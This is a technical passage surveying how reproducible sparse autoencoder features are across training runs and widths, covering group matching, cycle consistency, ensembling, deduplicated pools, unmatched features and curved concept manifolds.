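Let d and zₜ be the small feature's decoder direction and its coefficient on token t. For each member j of the group, let d′ⱼ and z′ⱼₜ be the same quantities, and let cⱼ = d·d′ⱼ be the decoder cosine. Then

coverage error = Σₜ (zₜ − Σⱼ cⱼz′ⱼₜ)² / Σₜ zₜ².

The coverage error compares only what the group contributes along the small feature's direction. Li's layer error compares complete contributions and would reject many real splits, because a Monday feature also encodes what distinguishes Monday from other days. If each day's feature has a cosine of 0.76 with the weekday feature, the layer error is at least 1 − 0.76², or about 0.43, even if the day features activate exactly when the weekday feature does, while the coverage error can still be zero.

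It also works for absorption. In the "starts with L" example, suppose the first letter and the word "lion" are equally strong on the "lion" token. Run B's lion feature then has a coefficient of 1.41 and a cosine of 0.71 with the letter direction, so it contributes 1 along that direction, the same as run A's "starts with L" feature. Adding the lion feature to the group lowers the coverage error from 0.05 to 0 on the whole sample, and from 1 to 0 on the "lion" tokens.

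A group should meet several conditions before anyone relies on it:

- The coverage error on new text is at most 0.25, the bound that Li uses for single pairs. For a claim about particular prompts, the group should meet the same bound there.
- No member belongs to another group. A blue-square feature would belong to both "blue" and "square", and its attribution would count twice. The researcher can merge the two groups and make a claim only about the combination, or refuse both.
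- The group does clearly better than a group of the same size built for an arbitrary direction. Since the full dictionary reconstructs most of the activation, enough members can imitate almost any feature.
- The members affect the metric in the same direction. If the Monday feature raises it and the Tuesday feature lowers it, the group's average is close to zero and describes neither.

At equal width, groups are less likely to help, as Li's tests of combined replacements showed.

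### Features that persist across widths

Many features can be matched one-to-one rather than to a group. Peng and colleagues matched dictionaries of width 4,096 with each of the five larger ones they had trained, up to a width of 131,072. On gemini-embedding-2, 72.6% of the features had a one-to-one match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. On llama-embed-nemotron-8b, an embedding model from Nvidia, the share was 69.4%. Matching by the correlation of activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%, respectively.

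Part of the shortfall is unrelated to width. On the Gemini model, 27% of the features lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, but 13% lacked one even in another run of the same width. The number of selected features also matters. The table below gives the share of features with a match in every larger dictionary, first for the original runs and then after Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller dictionary with k = 128.

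| Width and original k | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096, k = 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768, k = 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Peng and colleagues explain this persistence with a theorem they call the recovery principle. It assumes that the model's representations consist of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common, then a dictionary of width m recovers every atom with

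pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. Any atom that passes this test for a small dictionary also passes it for a larger one, because T(m) shrinks as m grows. The same atoms should therefore appear in both.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Every representation is an exact sum of atomic directions with nonnegative coefficients, and small sets of these directions are well separated.
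- Every input contains exactly K atoms, and the SAE may use the same number.
- The SAE's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible.
- Each atom appears often enough without any given other atom, and the coefficients vary over their whole range.

A hierarchy violates the last assumption, since "lion" never appears without "starts with L". A second theorem covers families with one parent and two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. It guarantees only that some feature is active on the right inputs, and leaves the decoder directions partly undetermined. If the parent has direction a and coefficient z, and the child has direction b and coefficient w, then for any λ ≥ 0

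za + wb = (z + λw)a + w(b − λa).

Both sides of the comparison use two features that are active on the same inputs, but the child feature's direction differs. A child feature could therefore be active on the same inputs in two runs and still have a low cosine similarity between its decoder vectors.

The same identity shows where the theorem differs from Chanin and colleagues' analysis. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which subtracts some of the child's coefficient from the parent's. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can be more strongly active than the parent, so any negative λ would sometimes make the parent's new coefficient negative, which an SAE cannot represent. The theorem also allows the SAE as many features as there are atoms in the input, so it does not need to economize on features.

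The theorem guarantees much less than the experiments found. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary of width 4,096 is guaranteed to recover only about 64 atoms even with C = 1, whereas almost 3,000 features persisted. Peng and colleagues also found much better recovery in simulations than the theorem guarantees. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but the theorem doesn't predict the 70% figure.

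### Parent features that vanish and return

Splitting suggests general features disappear as dictionaries grow. Under the recovery principle, they should return once a dictionary is large enough to hold both these parent features and their more specific children. Peng and colleagues tested this on single words by finding the feature that best identifies words starting with "a". The table shows how often that feature was active on words with four different beginnings.

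| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate features replaced the general "a" feature on most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and their decoder directions contained part of the "a" direction, as happens in absorption. At width 131,072, the general feature was again active on nearly all the words, alongside features for the two-letter beginnings. Across word beginnings, places and species, average recovery of both general and specific categories was also best at one of the two largest widths.

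The increase in k from 32 to 128, rather than the greater width, may have brought the general feature back. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues trained the smaller dictionaries with k = 128, and they suggest that splitting may result mainly from too small a k. The experiment doesn't show whether a very wide dictionary with k = 32 would recover the general feature. A researcher who finds many split features can try a larger k before building groups, although a larger k also lowers the overlap between runs.

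This bears on the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, who see the features of large dictionaries as combinations of those in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues describe the opposite case. In their dictionary of width 4,096, one feature mixed the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and their largest dictionary had separate features for each. Both can happen, because Leask and colleagues' SAEs used about 42 features per token at almost every width, and if that is too few to cover the concepts in a token, training can favor combinations even in a very wide dictionary. Nobody knows how many concepts a typical token contains, so the dispute remains open. Since either case is possible, matching may require pairing one feature in either dictionary with a group of features in the other.

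The 70% figure does not rule out splitting or absorption among the persistent features either. A decoder match shows that a feature's direction survives, but the feature may no longer activate on some of its earlier inputs. Matching by activation is a better check, but in the "starts with L" example, a feature could lose half its inputs and still have a correlation of 0.70. The results also come only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest activations inside language models as a natural next test.

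### Absorption and differences between seeds

Absorption could also explain why runs of equal width differ, if each run absorbed different words. Paulo and Belrose argue that it isn't the main cause. Absorption should increase when an SAE selects fewer features or trains for longer, but in their experiments both changes made runs more similar. Only greater width both increases absorption and reduces the overlap between runs.

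Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they caution that the metric may have missed it. Researchers have mostly used the metric on the residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer, and it isn't tuned for the feedforward outputs that Paulo and Belrose studied.

Their argument from trends doesn't depend on that metric, and the geometry of absorption supports it. Absorption in a case like "short" changes the encoder cosine by about 1% and doesn't change the general feature's decoder direction, so it would rarely make a matched feature unmatched. Absorption can therefore be present in pairs that count as shared, where it distorts an average without lowering the overlap.

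## Combining matches across more than two runs

Three runs produce three pairwise matchings, which can be inconsistent with each other. Feature 12 in run A may match feature 80 in run B, and feature 80 may match feature 5 in run C, while run A's feature 12 matches a different feature in run C best. Anyone who pools several runs has to decide which of these matches to trust.

### One anchor, all pairs or clusters

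The option that takes the least computation is to pick one run as the anchor and match every other run to it, which requires nine matchings for ten runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with one GPT-2 run and 95 others. An anchor suits a claim that starts from a single run, as when someone wants to check a circuit they have already described. But the analysis leaves out any feature missing from the anchor, even if every other run contains it. The result also depends on the choice of anchor, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with five anchors, and Lim and colleagues averaged theirs over three.

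Matching every pair of runs treats all runs alike but takes R(R − 1)/2 matchings for R runs, which is 45 for ten runs and 4,560 for 96. At a width of 65,536, one exact matching takes a few hours, so 45 would take one machine days. Choi and colleagues report scores averaged over all pairs of their runs.

Scores from different pairs of runs are not independent measurements, and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* treats pairwise statistics as dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, and one badly trained run lowers the scores of eight of them. Recomputing the average with each run left out in turn gives a better idea of the uncertainty than the spread of the 36 scores.

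A cluster is a set of features from different runs that seem to be the same feature, with at most one from each run. Pooling needs clusters because an average requires a definite set of features. Clusters are easy to build from pairwise matches if those matches are consistent with each other, but the matches are often inconsistent.

### Matches do not chain

Take an anchor feature with decoder direction a, and let b and b′ be its matches in two other runs. All three have length one, and both matches have cosine c with a. Each match then consists of a part along a and a deviation from it:

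b = ca + su and b′ = ca + su′,

where s = √(1 − c²), and u and u′ are directions perpendicular to a. The cosine between the two matches is

b·b′ = c² + s²(u·u′).

If two features each have a cosine of c with the same anchor feature, the cosine between them can be as low as 2c² − 1, which happens when they deviate from the anchor in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees, so two features that both match the anchor at that level can be about 91 degrees apart. To guarantee a cosine of 0.7 between them, each needs a cosine of at least √0.85, or about 0.92, with the anchor.

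Opposite deviations are the worst case. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine is close to c².

| Cosine of each match with the anchor | Cosine between the matches, worst case | Cosine between the matches, unrelated deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
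| 0.922 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Two features that each barely pass the threshold for matching a third typically have a cosine of about 0.49 with each other. In Song and colleagues' comparison of descriptions, most pairs in that range did not describe the same concept.

Using only cosines with the anchor can also understate the agreement between runs. If u and u′ are nearly the same, the two matches agree closely with each other but less closely with the anchor. Calculating the cosines between the matches corrects both errors, and it takes little compute because it involves only features that have already been matched.

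### Checking for cycle consistency

A set of matchings is cycle-consistent if following matches around any loop of runs leads back to the starting feature. Researchers in computer vision face the same problem when they match points across many photographs. *Multi-Image Semantic Matching by Mining Consistent Features* (2017) states the condition for any three images. For three runs it reads

P_AC = P_AB P_BC,

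where P_AB is a table with a 1 wherever a feature of run A matches a feature of run B, and zeros elsewhere. With a similarity threshold the equation is too strict, because runs A and C may share a feature that run B lacks. The sensible requirement is then that every match reached through B also appears among the direct matches between A and C.

Matchings are cycle-consistent if they come from assigning every run's features to a shared list of concepts, called the universe, as *Higher-order Projected Power Iterations for Scalable Multi-Matching* (2018) explains. For each run, a table X assigns every feature to one entry on the list, without using an entry twice. Two features match if they have the same entry, so P_AB = X_A X_Bᵀ. Each entry corresponds to one cluster of matched features.

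Matching runs in pairs does not guarantee that the matches will be consistent across three or more runs. *C²M³* (2024), which aligns the neurons of three or more networks in order to merge them, shows that going from model A through B and C and back to A does not return the original model. It instead maps all the networks to one universal space at once. *Model Merging* (2026) adds that even with two networks, the alignment from A to B need not be the inverse of the one from B to A. An exact one-to-one matching of two SAE dictionaries avoids this second problem, apart from ties, because it uses the same table of cosines in both directions, but nearest-neighbour matching can still give different matches in each direction.

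For SAE runs, the check has three steps:

1. Match every pair of runs directly and apply the threshold.
2. For every three runs, follow each accepted match from the first run to the second and from there to the third.
3. Look up the direct match between the first and third runs, and record whether it is the same feature, a different feature or missing.

Three runs form one triple, five form 10 and ten form 120. A missing direct match often means that similarity faded along the chain. For instance, two links with similarities of 0.75 can leave a direct similarity of 0.56. A direct match to a different feature suggests near-duplicates or a split. At a width of 16,384, a random partner would close the loop about once in 16,384 tries, so chance cannot explain a high share of closed loops. Paulo and Belrose computed all the matchings needed for this check across nine runs, but do not report the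 result.

Matches between other runs that go through an anchor pass the check automatically, since the anchor acts as the universe. The check is therefore informative only if the researcher has matched the other runs to each other directly. Matches produced by permutation synchronisation also pass automatically, because these methods treat pairwise matchings as noisy and look for a consistent set close to them. *Synchronisation of Partial Multi-Matchings via Non-negative Factorisations* (2018) extends the methods to features that lack a partner in some runs. They are useful for building clusters, but the consistency of their output is no evidence that the clusters are right, so the share of closed loops has to be calculated from the original matchings.

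A simple rule is to keep only clusters that have a member from every run and whose members all match each other directly. This becomes too strict as the number of runs grows. With ten runs, a feature that appears in 90% of runs, independently each time, has only a 39% chance of appearing in all nine runs other than the one where it was first found. A more practical rule is to require that a cluster include features from a minimum share of the runs, and then compare those features with each other.

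Biologists and statisticians have long dealt with similar problems. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, repeat a matrix factorization from many random starts, scale every component to length one and discard those without close neighbours in about 30% of the runs. The discarded components often merge or split real ones. They then cluster the rest, take the median of each cluster and refit the coefficients with the medians held fixed. An SAE would also need refitting, because an averaged decoder direction has no encoder fitted to it. Statisticians call the problem label switching. A mixture model describes data as coming from several groups, and the numbering of the groups can change from one estimate to the next. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, argues that one can estimate the weight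 of, say, the group with the largest variance, but not the weight of "group 1", because the numbering is arbitrary. Relabelling is hardest when the model has more groups than it needs, according to *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015), because the surplus groups merge, overlap or stay empty. An SAE with spare features presents much the same difficulty.

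### How often a feature reappears

The reappearance rate of a feature is the share of other runs in which it finds a match. In Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs on GPT-2, the mean rate was about 75%, but the distribution has two peaks, because many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Both peaks are steep. Among features with a reliable automatic description, 6,547 had a rate of at least 95%, compared with 1,053 between 90% and 95%. At the low end, 1,020 had a rate below 5%, compared with 220 between 5% and 10%.

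Chance cannot produce this distribution, because if every feature had a 75% chance of appearing in each run, practically none would appear in at least 95% of runs. The features differ in how reproducible they are, and the mean describes few of them. Depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures one uses, 38% or 47% of the features appear in between 5% and 95% of runs. These features must appear in roughly 60% to 65% of runs on average for the overall mean to be 75%.

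Paulo and Belrose found the same unevenness with their stricter criterion. They trained nine runs on Pythia-160M, used each in turn as the base and counted the features with no match in any other run. They repeated this for every smaller combination of runs. With two runs, 42% of features had a match. With all nine, about 35% still occurred in only one run. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight runs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have no match. The same features must therefore repeatedly go unmatched. The other 65% must reappear fairly often. If 42% is typical of all pairs, they appear on average in about 65% of the other runs (0.42/0.65).

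The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as runs were added, and a power law with a constant term fitted the decline significantly better than one without. Paulo and Belrose conclude that, at least with a small number of runs, some features will never have a counterpart in another run. But nine runs are few for estimating the level at which the share stops falling, and the constant could be smaller than the fit suggests.

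### What three, five or ten runs can tell

If the runs are independent and a feature has a true match rate p, its number of matches in N other runs follows a binomial distribution. The observed match rate then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The probability that the feature matches in all N runs is pᴺ. Setting pᴺ to 0.05 gives the lowest true rate compatible with a match in every run, at 95% confidence.

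| Runs, including the anchor | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | True rate if all other runs match | True rate if none match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 points | at least 22% | at most 78% |
| 5 | 25 points | at least 47% | at most 53% |
| 10 | 17 points | at least 72% | at most 28% |
| 96 | 5 points | at least 97% | at most 3% |

Three runs give little evidence about how consistently an individual feature recurs. Even if the feature has a match in every other run, it takes 29 other runs, or 30 in total, to conclude with 95% confidence that it recurs in at least 90% of runs.

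Sorting features into common and uncommon ones takes fewer runs, because the distribution has two peaks. Suppose, roughly as in the GPT-2 results, that 60% of features have a true match rate of 95%, 30% have a rate of 50%, and 10% have a rate of 2%. Of the features that match in all the other runs, 88% belong to the 95% group with three runs, 96% with five, and 99.8% with ten. But with ten runs, requiring a match in all nine others excludes 37% of that group. Requiring at least eight of the nine keeps 93% of the group, and 99% of the accepted features belong to it.

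Lim and colleagues found that extra runs helped when they tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run. When they based the stability labels on more than three runs, neighbour crowding's score as a predictor rose from 0.812 to 0.857, probably because fewer features were mislabelled.

Three runs are often enough to estimate the average overlap of whole dictionaries, since each comparison covers thousands of features. Five is a reasonable minimum for deciding which features to pool, and ten for reporting a rate for each feature.

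### Averaging reconstructions instead of features

It is possible to combine runs without matching anything. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs from different random starts and average their reconstructions, a method they call naive bagging. For J runs,

x̂ = (1/J)(D₁z₁ + … + D_J z_J) + c̄,

where c̄ is the average offset. This is the output of one large SAE. Its dictionary contains all the decoder directions side by side, and its coefficients are the original ones divided by J. Eight runs of width 16,384 give a dictionary of 131,072 features, in which a feature that all the runs learned appears eight times.

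Reconstructions can be averaged across runs because each one is a vector in the model's own activation space, where entry 1 means the same thing in every run. Reordering a run's features changes neither its reconstruction nor the average. Averaging coefficients and directions by index, however, gives a result that depends on feature order. Suppose two runs both reconstruct an activation as 2m + n, where m and n are the directions for month names and negation, but list the two features in opposite orders. The average of the reconstructions is 2m + n. Averaging by index gives both features a coefficient of 1.5 and the direction (m + n)/2, which add up to 1.5m + 1.5n.

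Averaging also improves the reconstruction. Gadgil and colleagues split the expected squared error into the error of the average over all possible runs, B, and the variation of single runs around that average, V. With J independent runs, the error is

B + V/J.

Only the second term shrinks. Their results for one run and for eight are enough to solve for both terms:

| Model and SAE type | Error, one run | Error, eight runs | Explained variance, one run | Explained variance, eight runs | V as a share of the error of one run |
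|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L, ReLU | 41.7 | 35.1 | 87.5% | 89.5% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 33.0 | 24.7 | 90.6% | 92.9% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | 716.7 | 234.1 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 77% |

On GELU-1L, a small one-layer model, more than four fifths of the error is common to all the runs, so averaging across runs can't remove it. On Gemma, most of the error is specific to each run. The model and the type of SAE both change from row to row, so the table doesn't show which one causes the difference.

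Gadgil and colleagues also report that bagging raises stability from 0.677 to 0.731 on Pythia-160M. They score a feature's stability as its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other training runs. Part of the gain may therefore come simply from having more candidates, since an ensemble of eight has eight times as many features as a single autoencoder.

Repeated features make a concept harder to remove. If all eight runs have a feature for it, deleting one copy removes only about an eighth of the concept's contribution. On a benchmark that deletes the features tied to one concept and measures the effect on classifiers, bagging lowered the score from 0.264 to 0.016 on Pythia-160M and from 0.096 to 0.016 on Gemma. In a test on Pythia-70M that removed 20 gender-related features to correct a biased classifier, bagging did worse than a single SAE for three pairs of professions and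 no better for the fourth. The same test gave mixed results on the two larger models.

Bagging gives a coherent average of the runs' reconstructions, but one concept's contribution is spread over its copies, so adding it up still requires matching those copies. Gadgil and colleagues' other method, boosting, avoids many of the repeats by training each SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. Because the SAEs learn from different inputs, boosting is unsuitable for checking whether a finding recurs.

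### A deduplicated pool

Gerasimov and colleagues keep one copy of each feature instead. They go through the features of all the source runs in order and add a feature to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears among the source runs and fill a new dictionary of the usual width (16,384) with the most common ones. Finally, they train this dictionary on about 2 million more tokens.

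This dictionary explains nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. One built from the least common features did much worse, worse even than an SAE trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. Four source runs were enough to fill most of the new dictionary with features that reappear often. The new SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on two standard benchmarks, including 0.850 against 0.818 for how well automatic descriptions predict a feature's activity, and slightly lower on two others that involve removing features.

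The pool has the same weakness as an anchor. Each entry is the first feature of its kind in the list and replaces others that lie within 46 degrees of it, so two of the replaced features may have little in common. Changing the order of the runs can also change the entries. Comparing the features that each entry replaces with one another would reveal the doubtful cases.

The extra training also changes the features. In one experiment, all the selected features had reappearance rates of about 0.3 or more before this training, but some had lower rates afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less reproducible directions can be useful for reconstruction. A feature's rate and description from the pool may therefore no longer apply, so anyone who wants to use the new dictionary as a common reference has to match the finished version against the source runs again.

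## Why some features have no match

About a third of the features in Paulo and Belrose's nine runs had no counterpart in any other run. How to handle such a feature depends on why it has no match. If it is noise, dropping it loses no information. If it stands for a concept absent from the other runs, its attribution is real but rests on a single run. If the other runs split the same concept differently, several of their features share its attribution.

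### Four explanations

Each explanation points to a different observation.

| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| Noise or too little training | Removing the feature hardly affects the reconstruction of new text, or further training changes its direction. |
| A real concept that the other run missed for lack of capacity | Adding the feature to the other run's dictionary lowers that run's reconstruction error. |
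| An arbitrary choice among equally good features, made possible by spare capacity | The feature overlaps with another feature in its own run, and both resemble the same feature in the other run. |
| An arbitrary choice of axes within a shared subspace | A few of the other run's features represent it together, although no single one does. |

More than one explanation can apply to the same pair of runs. A single dictionary can have too few features for rare concepts and too many for common ones.

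### How much unmatched features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues compared unstable features in their GPT-2 runs, which recur in at most 5% of other runs, with stable features, which recur in at least 95%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable features on 0.44%.

To compare the importance of stable and unstable features, the researchers set the coefficients of N randomly chosen stable features to zero, and separately those of 4N unstable features, repeating each draw ten times. Given how often the features activate, masking the unstable set removes about 1.6 times as many activations as masking the stable set. But masking the unstable set reduced explained variance far less, and it raised GPT-2's next-token loss far less when the masked reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

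Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the coefficients. Removing a feature with coefficient z and decoder direction d, while leaving the other coefficients alone, changes the squared error by

z² + 2z(r·d),

where r = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In a well-trained SAE, little of r should lie along d on average, so the cost is roughly z². Gerasimov and colleagues did find that more of the stable features have very large coefficients. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues could predict a feature's stability from its mean coefficient when active with a score of 0.780, compared with 0.610 for its activation frequency.

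Frequency is a less reliable guide to whether a feature has a match. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the most frequent features had a counterpart in all eight other runs and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched features were active more often than features with a counterpart in every run.

Some weak features may need more training. Lim and colleagues found that 15% of features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion, not counting rarely active features or those that matched in only one of the two other runs. Undertraining is therefore a good first guess when runs are short. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs, the unstable share levelled off at roughly 8%, which undertraining doesn't explain.

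### Unmatched features with good descriptions

If unmatched features were noise, a language model should struggle to describe them. Paulo and Belrose tested feature descriptions by asking a language model to predict, from the description alone, which of 200 passages activated the feature. Half did, so guessing would score 0.5, and the average over all features was 0.72.

Some unmatched features scored much higher. One responded to definite articles and other words typical of disclaimers, licences and court documents, and its description scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine of only 0.27. The partner's description mentioned punctuation and short connecting words, and scored 0.46. The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.865.

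Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for their contrast, so they don't show how common such features are. Across all features, those found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a substantial share of the features found in only one run also scored well.

The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ in content. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. One unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tor", while a stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds in 88 of 100 cases. Unstable features therefore tend to detect spelling and punctuation, which are real but narrow properties of text.

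A good description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, descriptions of SAE features from Pythia models with random weights scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network still carries information about its input words, so a feature can respond reliably to a type of word even though the network has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for SAEs whose encoders stayed at their random starting values, with about 30% of the features scoring above 0.7.

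A good description of an unmatched feature is evidence that the feature doesn't activate at random, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. For example, if the first run has a feature for articles in legal documents, the second run may have missed it, or may have one feature for articles and another for legal text and use both where the first run uses one.

### Too few features and too many

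A dictionary that is too small must leave out some concepts, and two runs may leave out different ones. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 features on artificial data with 800 concepts. The features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.75 with their best-matching concepts, and the features of two runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.60 with each other.

The shortage is worse for rare concepts. In a version of this experiment, Song and colleagues divided the 800 concepts into ten equal groups and made each group's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. If pᵢ is the frequency of group i, the number of features that the SAE devoted to it was roughly proportional to

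pᵢ^1.34.

Under this formula, the most common group accounts for 34% of the inputs and gets about 36 of the 80 features. The rarest group accounts for 3.4% and gets only about 2 features for its 80 concepts, so two runs are unlikely to learn the same 2.

A dictionary with too many features creates a different problem, which Song and colleagues call selection ambiguity. Several features fit one concept about equally well, and different runs select different ones. They use this to explain the gap mentioned earlier, where an SAE with 160 features for 80 concepts scored 0.95 for recovering the true concepts but 0.77 for agreement between runs.

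The 0.95, however, is an average over only the 80 features that best match the concepts, while the 0.77 is an average over all 160. If the 80 useful pairs had a mean cosine of 0.90 and the surplus pairs a mean of 0.64, the overall mean would be 0.77. Spare capacity can therefore produce many unmatched features even when both runs have found every concept.

Both problems can occur in one dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes ReLU SAEs trained on points around a circle. Their loss kept falling as they divided the circle more finely, and levelled off only after dozens of features. An SAE trained on a real model might use extra features for a common concept instead of learning rarer concepts.

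Widening the dictionary can either reduce or increase the share of unmatched features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features at layer 4 of GPT-2 fell from 21.9% to 8.8%, as expected if the smaller dictionary lacked capacity. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%. Spare capacity could explain the rise, but so could dead features.

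### Different axes for the same subspace

Suppose run B has three perpendicular features, and run A has a feature that points equally along all three. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√3, or 0.58, so it matches none of them at the usual threshold of 0.7. But it lies entirely in the subspace they span. The two runs have recovered the same subspace but represent it with different axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the decoder directions of their 96 GPT-2 runs. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable features occupy, using the effective rank

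ER = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ

and the σₖ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions. If the directions spread evenly over n dimensions, the effective rank is n. Sets of equal size gave these values in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space:

| Features | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Approximate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Recur in at most 1% of runs | 0.587 | 451 |
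| Recur in at most 5% of runs | 0.649 | 498 |
| Recur in at least 95% of runs | 0.808 | 621 |
| Recur in at least 99% of runs | 0.804 | 617 |

The main directions of the unstable features in one run covered the unstable features in another run nearly as well as those in the original run. This means that unstable features occupy a similar region across runs, even though individual ones rarely recur. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions in one run worked about as well in another.

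This is weaker evidence for a choice of axes than it may seem. A region of 450 to 500 dimensions is most of the space. Two unrelated sets of random vectors would also share their main directions if both followed the covariance of the activations, so the comparison needs such vectors as a baseline. The classifier shows that unstable features have something in common across runs, but not that one run's features are combinations of another's.

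### A synthetic model with a shared plane

To test whether a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts had ordinary, unrelated directions. The other 20 all lay in a single plane, a subspace of rank 2. In symbols, the dictionary stacks two blocks,

W = [D; UV],

where D has 80 rows and 32 columns, U has 20 rows and 2 columns, and V has 2 rows and 32 columns. Every row of UV is a combination of the two rows of V.

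Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen concepts, so it contained 1.6 concepts from the plane on average. When two concepts from the plane occur together, their sum also lies in the plane, and many other pairs of directions can produce the same sum. The individual directions are therefore much harder to identify from the data than the plane itself.

TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary concepts almost perfectly, and the features for these concepts reappeared in nearly every run. Features for the 20 concepts in the plane reappeared at a rate of about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. As a group, they still had a lower effective rank than the ordinary features, and their subspaces from different runs overlapped more than random subspaces would.

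Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low match rate. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees on either side, which covers about a quarter of all directions in a plane. If another run had 20 features at random angles in the same plane, at least one would fall within this range with probability 1 − 0.747²⁰, or 99.7%. The learned features must therefore point partly out of the plane, or the SAEs must use far fewer than 20 features for it.

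Some information about the individual concepts survives. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable feature was active, and added that feature's contribution back to the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the SAE represents the ordinary concepts correctly, the result should be close to the true concept in the plane. Clustering these vectors gave directions noticeably closer to the true ones. The method requires the number of hidden concepts to be specified in advance. Putting the new directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve explained variance.

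Gerasimov and colleagues use a synthetic model to show that a shared low-rank subspace is sufficient to make features unstable. They note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

Other results make it doubtful that a choice of axes is the main cause everywhere. For example, Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions recur more, although such regions seem to leave more room for rotation. They argue that these features aren't just matching some nearby direction in a shared subspace, because matched features are active on the same tokens. The token evidence covers only matched features, so it doesn't show what happened to the rest. Unstable features could be far from their nearest neighbours and still lie in a shared region of several hundred dimensions.

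Li's attempts to replace a feature with a combination of features from another run also rarely succeeded, as described earlier. This may count against the idea that the runs merely chose different axes, but the test can miss rotated axes. Run B's three features carry everything in their shared subspace, including what run A's other features contribute there, so a weighted sum of them can differ from the one feature Li wanted to replace. Li also used ReLU SAEs on vision encoders, while the evidence for shared subspaces comes from TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

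### Curved concepts

Some concepts may not have one correct set of features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models often represent a concept with continuous values along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface. Moving the activation from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday" changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

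An SAE can represent such a curved shape only with straight directions. It can use a few features as coordinates for the whole shape, or give each stretch of the curve its own feature, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In Llama, they mostly found a mixture of the two, in which the features outnumber the shape's dimensions and partly overlap. Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some features for the decade and others for the final digit. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where much of the team works, gives the example of temperature. One feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of the same curve.

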